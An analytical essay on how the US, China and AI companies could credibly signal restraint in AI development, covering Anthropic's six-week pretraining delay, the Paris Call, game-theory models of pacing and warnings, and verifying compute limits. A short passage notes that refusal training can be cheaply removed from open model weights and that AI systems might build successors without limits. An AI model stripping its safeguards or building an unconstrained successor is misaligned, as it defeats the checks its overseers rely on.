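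CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that a signal can be especially powerful when the two act together. A law that required every American developer to slow down would be much better evidence of the US government's intentions than one company's decision to do so, because the government would be restraining companies that wanted to go faster.

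### Anthropic's training delay

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei also said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, according to the passage of the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

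That makes the delay more informative than an earlier one at OpenAI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Sam Altman as saying that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training. Almost any company would pause training after such a breach, whatever it thought about racing.

It is less clear how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead. But delaying one training run may set a company back by less than the length of the delay, because its researchers can keep working in the meantime.

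Anthropic may also recover some of the cost. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits joined because of the company's responsible practices, and that these practices sometimes attract customers too. Those benefits could explain some restraint, but they would have to be large to justify a six-week delay in a close race. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, doubted that Anthropic's call for a global slowdown was genuine and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The delay is modest evidence against that view.

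Outsiders can't see whether pretraining has begun, so for now they mostly have to rely on Anthropic's statements. The company has started working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's, who could confirm a future delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked for something similar after earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

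Beijing also has reason to be skeptical. In the same essay, Amodei argues for coordinating with China on safety, keeping export controls, and making sure that authoritarian states do not build AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei also asks for three bills as other ways to slow or restrain China. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that an American company was willing to slow down a little, provided that China had to slow down more. Amodei can hold these positions without hypocrisy, because someone can fear both carelessly developed AI and Chinese AI, but they make the delay a poor signal of goodwill toward China.

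### The Paris Call

States and companies both made promises in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France hosted on November 9, 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

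The declaration is an attempt at tying hands, but it binds its signers only loosely. Developers promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a company that refuses an evaluator can say that the case was not appropriate. Their promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training, is firmer, since an inspector could ask for a demonstration. Stanciuc points out that the signers set no shared risk limits. The wording also varies between versions. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian text omits the word, which may be only a drafting slip.

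Some signatories also had less to lose than others. Bahrain and Sierra Leone have no leading AI developer to restrain, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they would give up. Anthropic and OpenAI have much more to lose from outside testing.

Not signing the declaration is weak evidence of hostility. About 95% of the world's states were not on the Dutch list, and most of them have no plans to race. The absence of the United States and China matters more as a limit on what the declaration can achieve, because the two governments that most need to reassure each other have no obligations under it.

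The list is better evidence of the distance between American companies and their government, because three large companies accepted commitments that the government did not. A Chinese analyst who treated companies as arms of the state would reach contradictory conclusions about whether the United States had joined.

### Demonstrating restraint as power grows

Even a government that sent a clear signal today would still struggle to promise credibly how it would act after AI had made it much stronger. Patell and Guest consider an extreme case in which the United States gets AI so powerful that it can impose its will on other countries indefinitely. They are unsure that this is possible. But a rival that feared for its survival might attack first, so they ask how the United States could show that it would not use such an advantage to destroy other states.

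They identify two obstacles. The first, the power shift problem, is that incentives change as a state gets stronger. A penalty worth 1% of today's economy would be worth only 0.1% of an economy ten times as large. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. Suppose Beijing is 90% sure that the current American government is restrained, but thinks each of the next two elections has a 20% chance of replacing a restrained government with an aggressive one that stays in power. Then even if nobody lies, Beijing can be only 58% sure (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8) that Washington will still be restrained after both elections, which is less than the two-thirds needed for cooperation in the trust game.

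The power shift problem particularly weakens sunk and installment costs as signals. In ordinary signaling, an aggressive state doesn't send the signal because it costs too much. Here the aggressive state gains more than the restrained one from avoiding an early attack, since it plans to dominate everyone later. It will accept any cost smaller than that gain and wait.

Tying hands works a little better because the penalty falls on the state that breaks its promise. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But it would be hard to find a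 stake both large enough and acceptable to Washington, and a powerful enough America might take the chips back by force.

Another proposal is to make aggression impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Even a system that did refuse might invent something others could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without such limits.

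More modest steps are available now. Washington could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how models should behave, and Congress could tighten its oversight of first strikes and covert action. Some steps might backfire. If the Pentagon announced new rules for secret weapons derived from AI, rivals might conclude that such weapons were coming.

The modest steps could still matter, because a real rival would be uncertain about several things. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give a state this much power, a 40% chance that the United States would then get there first, and a 30% chance that it would use the advantage to destroy China's government. The combined chance is 6%. Measures that halved the last figure would reduce the combined chance to 3%, which might be enough to make a dangerous preventive attack look unwise. The main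 gap in Patell and Guest's case is that they offer no evidence about which measures Chinese leaders would believe.

### How competing developers could keep a slower pace

Companies may be able to restrain one another without trusting each other's motives. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to maximum speed. Safety research advances at its own steady speed, *g*, a fraction of the maximum. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

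Each firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own progress and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. What happens depends on the risk from racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as an equivalent constant rate of disaster:

- If risk is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- If risk is between that figure and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may either race or keep pace with safety.
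- If risk is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can keep a safe pace, and racing whatever happens no longer makes sense for both.

In one of their examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. With risk at 0.9, the same two firms could race or cooperate, depending on what each expects the other to do. A firm that briefly slowed down against a rival determined to race would earn about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. An account from Fudan University of one proposal for a pause makes a similar point, that a laboratory stopping alone would fall behind without doing much for safety.

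Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If firms can hide new models for six months, a cheater in this example can gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain a safe pace only if they can detect cheating quickly enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could speed up detection, so Anthropic's use of them may matter more than its six-week delay.

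The paper suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China. But its model assumes that both sides can see where the safe limit is and agree on how dangerous it is to pass it. AI developers disagree about both, and a government that thinks the danger is small will have little reason to slow down even if it can watch its rival perfectly.

### When a safety warning speeds up a rival

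Openness can also make a race worse. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders repair their systems, but competitors also learned that Anthropic had a model that could find the flaws.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) models this problem with a laboratory that finds proof of a danger and decides whether to publish it. A rival can believe the warning completely and still speed up, because dangerous findings are more common at advanced laboratories. The most advanced laboratories lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. The table compares Ding's results for one set of invented numbers with a world in which nobody can issue warnings.

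| Arrangement | Chance that a public warning speeds up the rival | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Public warnings, moderate reward for reporting | 61% | −0.02 |
| Public warnings, large reward for reporting | 100% | +0.08 |
| Public and confidential warnings, moderate reward | 8% | −0.16 |

Rewarding warnings produces more of them but also more racing, and a large enough reward makes everyone less safe. In the model, voluntary warnings always reduce risk when there is no outside reward, because a laboratory that cares only about preventing an accident won't publish unless the repairs outweigh the extra racing. A confidential channel to defenders helps because advanced laboratories can use it without alerting their rivals.

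Ding acknowledges that public records can't establish whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's plans, but Reuters' sources said the model worried Chinese officials. Although Anthropic was warning about a danger, those officials seem to have seen the model as a new American weapon.

Confidential warnings can be compatible with the openness that Fudenberg and Koh recommend. Companies that have agreed to a pace need to know whether the others are keeping to it, while companies with no such agreement may treat news of a rival's progress as a reason to hurry. Evaluators could confirm that a company was within an agreed limit without publishing what its best model can do.

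### Limits that outsiders could check

States could go further and agree on conduct that inspectors can measure, so that they would not have to determine the real purpose of each other's companies. Computing power is the usual candidate, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, large buildings and a lot of electricity. Two governments might limit the computing used in any one training run, or require outside tests before a run exceeds a certain size.

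Checking can even restrain a state with bad intentions. In the trust game, mutual restraint was worth 4 and a mutual race 2, and a state that valued leading alone at 5 would always race. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *d*, and the other side then races too, cheating is worth

5(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 5 − 3*d*.

That is less than 4 whenever *d* is above one third. Inspectors who caught cheating only half the time would be good enough, if they caught it early enough for the other side to respond. False accusations would raise the requirement. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest state 10% of the time, and each false accusation set off a race, they would need to catch cheating more than 40% of the time.

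Patell and Guest, drawing on a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, argue that a rival would have to believe both that the AI systems it knows about lack certain dangerous abilities or will not use them, and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. The second claim is especially hard to verify because it requires proof that something does not exist. Inspectors might have to track a large share of a country's chips to rule out a secret data center.

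The table gives a rough judgment of what outsiders could check at the end of 2026.

| Question | Can outsiders check it? | What they would learn about the company |
|---|---|---|
| Did a company publish the test results it promised? | Yes | Only what it publishes |
| Where are its largest data centers? | Mostly, from satellite images and power supplies | Little |
| Has it delayed a training run? | Yes, if it lets evaluators work inside | Its plans and perhaps its methods |
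| Did a run stay below a computing limit? | Not reliably without its cooperation | The size of its runs |
| Does a model lack a dangerous ability? | Only partly, by testing | The model's strengths and weaknesses |
| Is there a secret data center somewhere? | They can't rule it out | Possibly the location of every large group of chips |
| Will its government hold back next year? | No | Nothing |

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check an agreement, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one flexible kind of chip-based control could take several years to develop.

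A computing limit would also become less useful over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer chips, and some distill their rivals' models. When a model's weights are open, anyone can cheaply remove its training to refuse harmful requests, so a test of the original model proves little about the copies. The Paris Call's signers acknowledged this danger but did not agree on a remedy.

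### What inspection would reveal

An inspector who can read a company's code and training records can verify a great deal, but could also take its best ideas to a competitor. Intrusive inspection would be most useful between the United States and China, but it is also least acceptable there because the competitor might be a foreign army. Each evaluator with an employee's access is also one more person who might leak a model's weights, which Anthropic delayed its training partly to protect.

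Narrower inspections would help. A device attached to a group of chips might report only whether a training run had passed the agreed limit, without revealing the data or the method. Both sides would have to trust the device, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it. Britain's experience with Huawei suggests that a company will accept close inspection when its access to a valuable market depends on it, but that good inspectors can find hundreds of flaws and still offer only limited assurance.

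### Where cooperation could start

The United States and China could begin with steps that carry little risk if the other side is insincere. In September 2026, the White House moved to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. CSET recalls that the United States benefited from its direct line to Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A government could use a hotline to ask whether an attack by an AI agent was an accident before retaliating, though a hotline doesn't prove good intentions.

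*How to pace the US frontier*, a post by the AI forecasters at AI Futures Project, suggests that it may be good to introduce domestic rules before an international agreement. American rules on testing and training would let Washington promise conduct that it already had the power to enforce. China could do the same with its own developers. The rules might reassure a rival only slightly at first, because either government could repeal them, but inspectors would gain experience and companies would have to keep the records that a later agreement would need.

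In Ding's model, a confidential warning works because it reaches defenders without reaching the rival. The hotline cannot do this, because a warning from Washington to Beijing goes directly to the rival's government. Chinese banks could use a warning about a newly discovered ability to repair their systems, but Chinese laboratories could also learn from it what American models can now do. Reports of accidents that have already crossed a border would reveal less, so the two governments may find it easier to start with those.
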